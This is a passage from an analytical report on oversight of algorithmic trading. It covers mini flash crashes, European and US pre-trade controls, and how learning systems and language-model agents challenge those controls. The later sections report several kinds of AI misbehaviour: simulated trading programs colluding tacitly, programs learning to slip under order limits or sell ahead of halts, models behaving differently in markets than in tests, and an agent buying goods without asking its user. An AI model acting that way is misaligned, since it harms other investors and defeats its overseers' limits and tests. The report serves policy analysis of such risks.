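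### Mini flash crashes

Large crashes are too rare to give a useful count, so most research on frequency covers mini flash crashes in single shares. Under the usual definition, which comes from the data company Nanex, a mini flash crash occurs when a share's price moves by more than 0.8 per cent in one direction, up or down, over at least ten trades and in less than 1.5 seconds.

In *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017) searched the records of 478 S&P 500 companies from 2007 and 2008, before the controls existed. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) applied the same definition to 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 2021. The rates in the last column are calculated from their counts.

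| Period | Shares | Events | Events per share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | 478 | 5,529 | 5.8 |
| 2014 | 100 | 526 | 5.3 |
| 2021 | 100 | 1,461 | 14.6 |
| 2021, without American Airlines on 28 January | 100 | 1,017 | 10.2 |

American Airlines had 444 events on one day in January 2021, when investors who had bet against several popular shares were rushing to buy them back. Even without that day, the 2021 rate is well above the earlier rates.

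The samples differ too much for a clean comparison. The 2007–08 sample includes the worst of the financial crisis, when the events multiplied, which makes the later years look better. The later samples also contain only heavily traded shares, which should have fewer events. In 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares had 124, while Apple shares, with a more densely filled order book, had nine. On the other hand, the 2007–08 data recorded times only to the second, and a market with more trades meets the ten-trade condition more easily. These differences bias the comparison in both directions, but the counts give no evidence that mini flash crashes became rarer after the controls were introduced.

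The controls may have had little chance to prevent these events, because a large company's price band allows a move of 5 per cent and most of the events are far smaller. Someone who sold 100 shares at the bottom of a 0.8 per cent fall in a $100 share would lose $80.

The trading programs may not be the main cause either. Braun and colleagues found that in about 60 per cent of the events, one large market order moved the best price by at least 0.5 per cent, and a person could have sent it. In the later data, the gap between buying and selling prices began to widen beforehand, and the largest jumps came after little trading. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the usual cause is a brief shortage of waiting orders, whoever cancelled them. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, studied the four most volatile months between 2006 and 2011 and blamed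 market regulation. US rules protected only the best price on each exchange and let traders "sweep" one exchange's order book without waiting for better prices elsewhere. According to Braun and colleagues, Golub's team traced about 68 per cent of the crashes it studied to sweep orders.

Prices recovered to varying degrees. In 2007–08, about a quarter had almost recovered after a single trade. But fewer than 40 per cent recovered completely within 100 trades, and about 30 per cent regained less than a fifth of the move. The pattern was similar in 2014 and 2021. A hundred trades in a busy share can take only seconds, so these figures do not show where prices stood an hour later.

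### What particular rules did to markets

Studies of single rules have better designs, though they measure everyday trading conditions instead of accidents. The most favourable result concerns the US market access rule, whose last required checks began in November 2011. Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, found that the checks slowed orders enough to drive out some strategies that depended on speed. Market makers then had more time to update their quotes after news, so they lost less to faster traders. They offered better prices as a result, and the whole gain went to the investors who traded with them. The rule is easy to defend because it also made trading cheaper, even though nobody knows how many errors it has stopped.

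Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act, which took effect in May 2013, had a less favourable result. It required tags for algorithms, licences for high-frequency traders and limits on the ratio of orders to trades, according to FIA's *Regulating automated trading* (2014). *High-Frequency Trading and its Role in Fragmented Markets* (Haferkorn, 2017) compared large German companies' share prices on Deutsche Börse and a rival venue, Bats Chi-X Europe, and found that the gap between the two widened after the law. Fast arbitrage normally closes such gaps, so the law seems to have discouraged some of it. The wider gap costs investors money, but it does not show whether the market became safer.

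Evidence of a benefit comes mainly from Coombs's interviews. One compliance officer told Coombs that in the early days traders freely tested algorithms on the live market and dismissed the staff who tried to monitor them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Evaluating Germany’s Success in Regulating High-Frequency Trading* (2016). Coombs argues that the law gave compliance officers the authority to demand explanations and a reason to learn how the programs worked. This change could matter more than any effect on spreads, but the evidence for it is what a few insiders said about their own trade.

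The law did not stop fast traders from pulling back under stress, the behaviour that deepened the flash crash. The Bundesbank's *Significance and impact of high-frequency trading in the German capital market* (2016) compared trading in futures on German shares and government bonds during a week of the Crimean crisis in March 2014 and a calm week that June. The exchange had labelled high-frequency traders' orders, so the analysts could identify them directly. In volatile periods, high-frequency market makers temporarily offered less to trade. Other fast firms traded more and tended to follow the price, while slower traders did less. Both weeks fell after the law took effect, so the comparison cannot show whether the behaviour had become milder. The Bundesbank also warns that volatility may attract fast traders as well as result from their trading.

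The effects of fees on excessive orders depend heavily on how the fees are designed. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018) found that a fee in Oslo reduced the ratio of orders to trades and left market quality largely unchanged. They note that similar measures in Italy and Canada made trading harder, and they attribute the difference to Oslo's design, which spared orders that other people could trade with. India introduced a fee twice, in different forms. Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas, in *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*, found that market quality improved when the fee applied to all orders, but that a fee on only some orders had little effect.

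The Indian study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among traders or shares affected by a rule with the change among those unaffected. If spreads fall by 3 cents where the fee applies and by 1 cent elsewhere, the estimated effect of the fee is a 2-cent fall. This method requires an unaffected group, which the main controls on algorithms lack because they apply to almost everyone at once.

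An interruption to high-frequency trading gives a rough idea of the damage a ban would do. Clapham, Haferkorn and Zimmermann (2023), in *The Impact of High-Frequency Trading on Modern Securities Markets*, looked at 70 shares during an hour of trading on five days. When the fast firms lost their speed, the amount of trading barely changed, but it became substantially harder to trade without moving the price, and prices became somewhat more volatile. A permanent ban would probably do less damage than a sudden interruption, because slower market makers would have time to take the fast firms' place.

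### Europe's review of pre-trade controls

The evidence on MiFID II as a whole is mostly the judgement of supervisors. ESMA's September 2021 review found no fundamental problems with the regime and concluded that it had "overall delivered on its objectives", in the words of the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA publishes MiFID II review report on algorithmic trading* (2021). Seven months later, Citigroup's mistaken sale disrupted European share prices.

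That crash led supervisors to look at the firms. They began by sending questionnaires to a sample of them, and in January 2024 ESMA (2024) announced that it and the national authorities would run a coordinated review of how EU firms that trade by algorithm had implemented their pre-trade controls. For its part of the review, the Finnish Financial Supervisory Authority (2025) assessed how firms used hard and soft blocks.

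ESMA reported in July 2025 that most firms had built pre-trade controls into both their trading and their risk management. But in the same statement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025), ESMA found that the ways firms set up and governed those controls were "often divergent and not always robust". It issued its February 2026 guidance in response.

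The finding indicates that the controls exist but do not always work well. It came more than seven years after RTS 6 took effect and three years after an accident that had shown firms the danger of a missing limit. ESMA's summary does not report how many firms fell short or by how much, so it provides no basis for estimating how many large errors would get through. It also covers only one type of control, which is easier to inspect than a firm's testing.

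The United States has a similar problem with an older rule. Brokers have had to set reasonable limits on order size and credit since 2011, but FINRA, their self-regulatory body, still lists insufficient controls among its findings in *Market Access Rule*, including firms without such limits.

### Treasuries, sterling and crypto

Markets with weaker or different controls offer a rough comparison. If their crashes had been much worse than those in the stock market, the stock market's controls would look more valuable.

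On 15 October 2014 the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 16 hundredths of a percentage point and rose back between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. The price moved by only about 1.4 per cent, but this is one of the world's largest and steadiest markets. A joint report by five US authorities found no single cause. The bonds, unlike futures on them, had no common price bands or halts, and firms did not have to report their trades to a central database until 2017.

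Sterling fell by about 9 per cent against the dollar shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, and regained much of that within minutes. Spot currencies trade between banks and on many private platforms. No authority can halt all of this trading, and MiFID II's rules on algorithms do not cover it. A committee of central banks at the Bank for International Settlements blamed several causes, including the hour, when few experienced traders were at work. It thought an automatic pause in sterling futures in Chicago may have made the fall worse, because some firms relied on the futures price and withdrew when it disappeared.

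The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 was larger, and a different group of people bore the losses. Much crypto trading uses perpetual futures, contracts that track a coin's price and never expire. Traders need to deposit only a fraction of a position's value. A 5 per cent fall would wipe out a $1,000 deposit on a $20,000 position, so the exchange's software closes the position before the price falls that far. Each forced sale lowers the price and can trigger the next. After President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, the data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of forced closures in a day.

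When a crash leaves traders owing more than they deposited, the exchange first covers the gap from an insurance fund. If the fund runs low, the exchange closes other traders' profitable positions, a step called auto-deleveraging. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that several major exchanges did this on 10 and 11 October. Traders who hedged correctly and owe nothing can lose money as a result. For example, a trader might own $100,000 of bitcoin and hedge it with an equal bet on a fall. If the exchange closes the bet after a 5 per cent drop and the price then falls by another 10 per cent, the trader loses $9,500.

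| Event | Largest move | Recovery | Common halt for the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, May 2010 | About 9% (Dow, on the day) | Mostly within half an hour | Yes, but its threshold was too high |
| US Treasuries, October 2014 | About 1.4% in price | 12 minutes | None for the bonds |
| Sterling, October 2016 | About 9% | Much of it within minutes | None |
| Crypto, October 2025 | More than 10% (bitcoin) | Partial, over days | None |

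Treasuries and sterling recovered as fast as US shares had in 2010, even though their markets had fewer controls and no market-wide trading halt. This is evidence against the claim that oversight explains recovery. Buyers returned because the price was plainly wrong, and the largest banks have good reasons to trade government bonds and major currencies in any conditions.

Crypto differs from regulated markets in many ways besides its rules, so it is weaker evidence for regulation than it looks. Traders borrow far more, the market never closes, and coins are much more volatile than large companies' shares. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, a 2026 paper, explains that where users hold their own coins, an exchange often cannot pursue a debtor later, so its software has to settle the shortfall at once. A regulated futures market can demand more money from its members and has funds set aside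 in case a member fails. Those arrangements protected solvent traders long before anyone wrote rules for algorithms.

In March 2022 a surge in the price of nickel threatened to exhaust the London Metal Exchange's reserves for defaults. The exchange suspended nickel trading for about a week and cancelled a day's trades, which took profits away from traders who had done nothing wrong. A producer's huge bet on falling prices caused the surge, and no control on algorithms was designed to catch such a bet.

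Crypto crashes also seem to be more frequent. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) studies seven major cascades of forced selling in bitcoin futures between May 2022 and October 2025, about one every six months. Researchers cannot examine them as closely as the SEC and CFTC examined the flash crash, because Binance, the exchange in the study, no longer publishes records of individual forced closures.

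### Sixteen quiet years

Regulators most fear that trading programs will cause losses large enough to ruin many firms at once. Suppose that without controls such a disaster would have a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, or once in 50 years on average. The chance of getting through 16 years without one would be 0.98 to the power of 16, or 72 per cent. The absence of such a disaster since 2010 was therefore likely even if the controls were useless.

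| Average time between disasters | Chance of none in 16 years |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 3% |
| 10 years | 19% |
| 50 years | 72% |
| 200 years | 92% |

The record since 2010 makes it unlikely that disasters are very frequent. Ruling out an average of one every fifty years with the same confidence would take almost 150 years without a disaster.

The record should also change people's confidence in the controls only a little. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that the controls do nothing and that they have cut the risk from once in 50 years to once in 200. The probability of seeing these quiet years is 72 per cent if the controls do nothing and 92 per cent if they have cut the risk that much. Seeing them should therefore raise this person's confidence in the controls from 50 per cent to 56. For RTS 6, which has applied for less than nine years, the change would be smaller still.

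Counting more markets adds less evidence than it would if they were independent. If ten countries' markets were independent and each had a 2 per cent annual risk of disaster, the chance of all ten staying quiet for 16 years would be only 4 per cent. But the big markets share the same trading firms, similar software and the same economic shocks, so they amount to far fewer than ten separate trials. The survival of lightly controlled markets, such as currencies, is further evidence that disasters are rare, but it also weakens the case that the controls made them rare.

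Other changes since 2010 would also tend to make markets more stable. Firms have improved their software and monitoring, partly because they saw from Knight that a single bad release could destroy a company. Regulators also tend to act just after unusually bad periods, which are usually followed by calmer ones whatever regulators do. In March 2020, during the pandemic, the Federal Reserve bought government bonds on an enormous scale, which may have done more than any circuit breaker to keep markets going.

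### Success or luck

The best evidence that the rules have succeeded comes from controls whose effects are visible without statistics. US price bands now prevent a large company's shares from falling from $40 to a penny within seconds during the trading day, as some did in 2010. Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion of a mistaken order, $248 billion of it through hard blocks, whose effect can be explained without appealing to calm markets or lucky timing. The market access rule seems to have provided protection while making trading cheaper. Opportunities for error have also grown enormously, as the unexpectedly heavy traffic in the US audit trail shows. If the controls did nothing, accidents should have grown with the traffic, but the largest known accidents since Knight have cost the firms involved far less than Knight lost.

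Some of the same events can also be read as evidence of luck. At Citigroup, $189 billion of the mistaken order still reached the algorithm, and the firm sold so little of it partly because the algorithm was slow and the trader happened to notice the error. Knight found investors to rescue it in an ordinary week in August, and might not have found them in March 2020. Supervisors on both sides of the Atlantic keep finding firms with weak limits, which means many firms have been relying on not making a large mistake.

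For a single firm's error, the rules' success is the better explanation, because the records show particular limits stopping particular orders and show what happened where a limit was missing. The evidence is much weaker for a crash that starts when many sound programs react to one another. Price bands and halts are the main defence against such a crash, but August 2015 exposed serious faults in how they reopened trading, and no similar morning has tested the repairs since.

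Firms already hold data that could narrow the disagreement. ESMA expects them to record how often each pre-trade control is triggered. Supervisors could collect the number and value of the orders that hard blocks stopped and establish which were mistakes. They could then estimate, without waiting for a disaster, how often dangerous errors occur and what share of them the limits catch.

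## Trading systems that learn

Programmers wrote the instructions for most of the algorithms described so far. Some newer trading systems develop their own strategies from experience, and AI agents can plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. A cap on the value of an order works the same way for all of them. Tests, change reviews and the US ban on spoofing are less reliable when a program learns, because they depend on people knowing how it behaves or what its makers intended. Learning programs can also cause harm that no limit on orders would catch. In simulations, they have learned to keep prices favourable to themselves without communicating with each other.

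### How a trading program learns

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn the most. In trading, the reward is usually profit. The program might begin by buying random quantities of a share. After many thousands of rounds, it can estimate what each quantity earns in each situation. It then usually picks the quantity with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another in case the estimate is wrong. Programmers choose the reward, the information the program receives and the actions it can take. They do not write the strategy, and they may be unable to tell from the finished program why it buys 300 shares instead of 400.

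An agent built on a large language model starts with what the model learned from huge amounts of text. The firm gives it written instructions, such as "manage this portfolio cautiously", and the agent can read the news, make a plan and use other software. It is not a narrow system, since the same model can also write code or answer emails. The record of the trading rules is therefore weaker evidence about how to oversee such an agent, even if the firm uses it only to trade.

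### Collusion without communication

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning traders would compete with one another. In their simulated market, a few informed traders know what an asset is worth, other investors trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders. The researchers replaced the informed traders with reinforcement learning programs that could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate. The programs still earned more than competing traders would. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that such programs earn more by under-reacting to their information, which makes prices less informative and trading harder for everyone else.

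A simplified example shows why traders earn more by holding back. Two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112. Every share they buy raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price for all their shares.

| What the traders do | First buys | Second buys | Final price | First's profit | Second's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | 400 | $108.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
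| Both hold back | 300 | 300 | $106.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| First stops holding back | 450 | 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

Each trader earns $200 more if both hold back, and the people who sell to them get $2 less per share. But each could make another $225 in a single round by buying more, so the restraint lasts only if something discourages them from doing so.

The threat of punishment is one mechanism that can sustain restraint. If the second program responds to a price of $107.50 by competing in the following rounds, the first loses $200 a round compared with mutual restraint, so two rounds of punishment more than cancel its gain from buying more. The programs can learn this pattern from prices and profits alone. The threat works only if a program can tell from the price that its rival has bought more. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, this mechanism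 arises only when prices are not too efficient and the informed traders' advantage is not too large.

The other mechanism is a shared learning error, which the same paper calls "artificial stupidity". Suppose a large order either earns $3,000 or loses $1,000, with equal probability, while a small order always earns $800. The large order earns more on average, at $1,000. A program that loses $1,000 on its first large order may switch to small orders and never learn that large ones are better. A program that earns $3,000 on its first large order overestimates them, but it keeps placing them, and later results correct its estimate. Errors that make programs too cautious therefore last longer than errors that make them too bold. If all the programs learn in the same way, they all become too cautious, and together they keep the price at a level that benefits them. This happens even in efficient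 markets, so making prices more efficient would not prevent it.

Economists first found such behaviour in programs that set prices for goods, and that research gives an idea of how quickly and reliably it develops. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two identical firms whose programs saw only market prices and their own profits. The programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds. That would take almost six years for a shop that changes its prices once an hour, but about 14 hours for a trading program that acts once a second. In 36 per cent of the simulations, the programs had learned to punish undercutting severely enough to make a single round of it unprofitable. In the rest, a cleverer rival could have gained by undercutting them.

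There are reasons to doubt that real traders would do the same. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of earlier pricing experiments, notes that profits fell when programs could set prices in finer steps, and that some apparent punishment looked more like a pursuit of immediate profit. New traders can also enter real markets. In the example above, a third trader who knew what the share was worth could buy 300 shares while the other two held back, and make $900. The collusion would survive only if the newcomer also learned to hold back, or if few firms had the same information. The second condition is plausible where a few firms dominate, as six did in the London speed races.

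Such collusion would be hard to prosecute under existing law even if supervisors detected it. Competition law in the EU and the United States generally requires some agreement or coordination between firms, which is absent here. The US spoofing ban requires intent. In the Coscia trial, prosecutors could call the programmer to describe what the trader had asked for, but nobody asks a learning program to collude. The EU's market abuse rules depend more on the effects of orders, so they are easier to apply to a program. But they cover orders that mislead other traders, and a program that buys 300 shares when it could profitably buy 450 has not obviously misled anyone.

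### Language-model traders

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as sellers in a simulated market where buyers and sellers post prices continuously. The sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages. Some models colluded more than others, and instructions about oversight or urgency changed their behaviour. A firm could therefore alter how its agent competes by rewording the agent's instructions, without changing any code.

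Regulators worry more about many agents trading in the same direction at once, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information than human subjects had, and copied other traders less. But instructions to maximise profit could lead them to follow the herd when doing so was rational. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a trading game in which people usually produce a bubble and a crash. The models mostly kept the price near the asset's true value, and their strategies varied less than people's did.

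The low variety matters more for financial stability than the lack of copying. Agents that never observe each other will still sell together if they run on the same model and interpret the same news in the same way. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) simulated a stock market with agents instructed to trade as value investors, market makers or trend followers. The agents kept to these roles consistently, and Lopez-Lira warns that similar instructions could produce correlated behaviour across a real market.

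Markets can absorb many individual errors as long as the errors are independent, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*. Suppose 100 traders each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly selling after a confusing announcement. On average, five will sell. If they decide independently, the chance that 20 or more sell is less than one in a million. If they all use the same model and get the same answer, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 100 sell. Each trader's error rate is the same in both cases, so testing each trader separately would not reveal the difference.

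Most of these experiments used few agents, simple markets and models less capable than today's. They show what can happen, but not how often it would happen.

### The Bank of England's warnings

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave the fullest official account of these risks in a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She warned that agents responding in similar ways to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives had drifted from the original ones. She said existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic". The Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient, and Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift.

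The remark about human approval covers both payments and trading, but the point is newer for payments. Fast trading firms stopped having people approve individual orders long ago, and their regulators accepted this. Agents could extend autonomy to slower decisions that people still make, such as which assets a fund should hold.

Breeden mentioned several possible responses without proposing any of them as a rule. Authorities could check whether markets that use agents are resilient enough. Firms could build public policy aims into their agents' objectives. Authorities could also introduce something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that limits or stops trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a collapse.

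Firms are unlikely to adopt public aims voluntarily if rivals do not, because an agent that accepts a penalty for selling into a falling market will be left holding shares that other agents have sold. A market-wide switch would add most if it could stop AI agents alone, since price-based circuit breakers already stop everyone, whatever kind of program they use. But European tags identify the algorithm behind a trade, not the underlying model, and two firms' agents could run on the same model under different tags. Switching off the agents would also remove their buy orders. If agents had placed 40 per cent of the buy orders in a falling market, human traders and older programs would have to absorb the remaining sales with 60 per cent of the usual demand, much as in May 2010.

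The Bank is gathering evidence before it decides. In Project Logos, it is working with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements and with Germany's Bundesbank on a simulated market in which language-model agents act as portfolio managers. The project aims to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) shows that the Bank had described this kind of work to Parliament before Breeden's speech.

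Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, asked in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) whether AI models could threaten financial stability. Global Trading's article of the same name reports that he was concerned about "deep trading agents", which work with some autonomy and which human traders may not fully understand. These agents might collude in ways that evade detection, or make markets more volatile. Hall warned that firms' heads of trading would be held responsible. Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that in October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time.

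By November 2026, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers that other investors depend on, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). The answer to Parliament concerned the risk at the time it was given, so this warning does not contradict it. Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. The committee also accepted that harm could arise even if every agent pursued its intended objective, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The flash crash had already shown that much simpler programs could cause harm in this way.

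### How much agents trade today

Agents still do little trading. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) summarises a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026. Of the 196 firms that replied, 105 answered detailed questions about agents, and 80 per cent of those 105 had deployed agents.

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
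| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little live supervision | 2% |

Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two firms. No more than 9 per cent expected to be using agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades. Some practitioners say agentic traders are a long way off. Breeden agreed that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but thought this could change quickly.

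The survey covers only British regulated firms that chose to answer, and they described their own systems. It also provides little information about learning systems that nobody calls agents. A firm's execution algorithm may use a machine-learning model to decide when to send each part of an order, yet the firm could truthfully report that it has no autonomous agents.

Decision support, the largest category, could also affect markets. A program that only points out an opportunity falls outside ESMA's definition of algorithmic trading. If traders at 100 firms ask the same language model what to sall, and then set all the details of the orders themselves, their sales count as human trading. No algorithm tag would link those sales, even if they all resulted from the same model error.

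### What European law already requires

ESMA says in its 2026 guidance that the existing duties on algorithmic trading also apply to AI. A firm that trades with a learning system needs the same limits, tests, monitoring and kill switch as any other algorithmic trading firm. It must also retest the system after retraining it and be able to explain its algorithms.

How hard this duty is to meet depends on what counts as an explanation. A firm may be able to describe what its program was trained to do, what data it uses and how it behaves when prices fall. Explaining why it sent a single order is much harder, because the decision may depend on millions of learned numbers. A language model will give a reason if asked, but that reason may not be what produced the order. General descriptions will tell a supervisor something useful about most programs. Requiring a reason for every order would in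 effect ban many learning systems, and ESMA has not proposed that.

Relying on suppliers makes the duty harder to meet. According to 凤凰网, only 24 per cent of firms in the British survey said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Suppliers provided 53 per cent of the systems that firms considered most important. An EU firm in the same position could not give the explanation ESMA asks for without help, and its supplier might change the model without telling the firm.

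The EU's AI Act adds little to these duties. Its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to a list of high-risk uses. In finance, the list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not algorithmic trading. The omission fits the act's purpose, which is mainly to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. An unfair credit score harms an identifiable person, whereas a market crash spreads its losses over many investors. The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only in areas the list already covers and only because of risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Adding trading would probably take new legislation.

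### Should the rules single out AI?

The legal scholar Alessio Azzutti argues that MiFID II is too neutral about technology, and that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are stronger. MiFID II imposes the same requirements on a program with ten fixed instructions as on one that learns from billions of past trades. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, check the quality of its training data, and keep technical documents and automatic logs. People must be able to understand the system's limits and stop it. If the system keeps learning while in use, the provider must reduce the risk that the system's outputs will distort what it learns next.

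Two of these duties fill gaps. RTS 6 has no specific requirements for training data, so a firm can comply while using a program trained only on data from calm years, with no examples of a market without buyers. The duty on feedback also suits trading well. A program that buys heavily pushes the price up, and if it treats the rise as evidence that buying was right, it will buy even more next time.

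The AI Act is stronger on how a firm builds a system, but RTS 6 is stricter about what the system may do once it is running. RTS 6 requires limits that block an order before it reaches the market, and alerts within five seconds. The act has no equivalent to either, since it has to cover uses as different as exam marking and border control. For most uses on the act's list, companies check their own compliance, as trading firms do. Neither set of rules makes firms test how their programs will react to one another.

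There are also good arguments for neutral rules. The worst accidents in this history involved ordinary software. Knight's router followed old instructions, and the mutual fund company's algorithm in 2010 sold a fixed share of volume. Stricter rules only for AI would have applied to neither, and they would give firms a reason to describe their programs as something else. Rules that name a technology also go out of date, which was part of the CFTC's case against Regulation AT. The FCA's *The Mills Review* similarly says of finance in general that the growth of AI does not mean regulators should "rush to write rules", and that the FCA's focus on outcomes is the right basis.

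Neutral rules have not kept firms away from AI, since DIGIT reports that 86 per cent of the firms in the British survey were using it. This suggests that the rules are not too strict, but it doesn't show whether they are strict enough. Supervisors can also press firms about AI without new rules. The Bank of England now treats AI adoption as a core supervisory priority that it will discuss regularly with firms, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). *The Mills Review* itself predicts that as firms delegate more, the risks will shift from harm within one firm to harm across the system. Rules about outcomes are hard to apply to system-wide harm because no single firm causes it.

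The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A limit on order size need not mention AI, because a €500 million mistake does the same damage whichever program made it. But training data and shared models raise problems that conventional programs do not have, and that rules must address explicitly. MiFID II could keep its technology-neutral limits and add a few duties for systems that learn, without adopting the whole AI Act.

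### Which controls depend on understanding the program

| Control | What it relies on | What changes if the program learns |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on price, value and volume | The order | It still works, but the program may learn to trade just below the limit |
| Throttle on repeated execution | A count of how often a strategy has run | Little |
| Price bands and circuit breakers | Market prices | They still work, but the program may learn to sell before a halt |
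| Kill switch | Knowing which program sent the orders | It still works, but staff may find it harder to recognise a fault |
| Order records and tags | Orders and trades | They show what the program did, but not why |
| Tests before release | Similar behaviour in the test and in the market | They become much less reliable |
| Review of changes | Knowing what a change will do | Retraining can alter any decision |
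| Live monitoring | Knowing what is normal for the program | Normal behaviour may keep shifting |
| Ban on spoofing (US) | A person's intent | Intent may be impossible to prove |

The controls in the top half of the table require little or no knowledge of how the program works, and they include the hard blocks that stopped most of Citigroup's mistaken basket. But they will need adjustment to stay as effective, because a program that learns from rewards adapts to limits as it does to the rest of its environment. If orders above €1 million never trade, it may learn to send two of €600,000 instead, without anyone intending to evade the rule. ESMA already tells firms to add up the pieces of a large order, and a learning program makes such cumulative limits more important than limits on single orders. A program that has been through several halts could also learn to sell as the market nears the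 threshold for another, which would produce the magnet effect even if human investors were calm.

A kill switch is enough for a program that can only trade. A language-model agent might also have access to email, other software or an account at a second broker, so the firm would have to cut all these connections at once. Limiting the agent's access in advance is more reliable than remembering every connection in an emergency.

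Testing loses the most value when a language model replaces a conventional program. A conventional program usually gives the same response to the same data, so once it passes a scenario it should keep passing until someone changes the code. A language model's answers can vary from one run to the next. If a model passes 1,000 independent trials of a scenario, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. At 100,000 decisions a day, that could still mean up to about 300 failures. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in the market as it did in the test, and Breeden cited evidence that some models do not.

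Monitoring has a related weakness, because staff must know roughly what a program normally does to spot a fault. In the British survey, only about half the firms reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems. Staff will notice a sudden loss even without monitoring, but they may mistake a gradual change in how a program trades for successful learning until the market turns.

None of the limits in the table would detect collusion, because every order could be an acceptable size at a sensible price. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes a test that might detect it, which is to change a rival's price artificially and watch how the program reacts. A program that cuts its price after a rival's cut, and generally raises it after a rival's increase, behaves as a collusive strategy would. Competing firms also match each other's prices, so this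 reaction is a reason to investigate but does not prove collusion. A supervisor could adapt the test to trading by making a simulated rival buy more than usual and checking whether the program retaliates for several rounds. The supervisor would not need access to the source code, which firms resisted more strongly than any other demand in the dispute over Regulation AT. But it would need a working copy of the program, and no trading rule described here requires firms to provide one.

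## Which features of trading make oversight work, and what else shares them

The last premise of the argument is that other high-consequence narrow systems resemble trading algorithms in the ways that made oversight work. Several researchers have already proposed applying trading controls to AI agents, but a control works in a new setting only if that setting has what the control depends on. Pre-trade limits, for example, depend on a broker or exchange that can refuse an order. Self-driving cars, power grid controllers and biological design tools are all narrow, but each lacks something that trading controls need.

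### Proposals to copy trading controls

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) borrows most directly from stock markets. It covers AI agents that belong to different organisations and deal with one another. It recommends a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, so that people and other agents have time to respond, and tiered circuit breakers that pause or slow the agents when their actions become dangerously correlated.

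*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping markets for AI agents separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. A person would check the agents' transactions and other outputs before they affected the outside world. This is stricter than the trading rules, which let programs act on real markets without anyone approving each order. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns that if a market of AI agents grows up by accident with many links to the real economy, a crash like the flash crash could spread from one to the other.

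Another proposal is to control agents through payments. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton (2025) argues that authorities can measure and detect financial activity and exclude people from it, and that most of it passes through a few large institutions. Authorities could register the accounts that agents control, cap what an agent spends and cut off its access in an emergency. Denton mentions an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking its user first. A $20 cap would have stopped that purchase. But a cap wouldn't stop an agent from doing serious harm without spending money, such as by sending an email.

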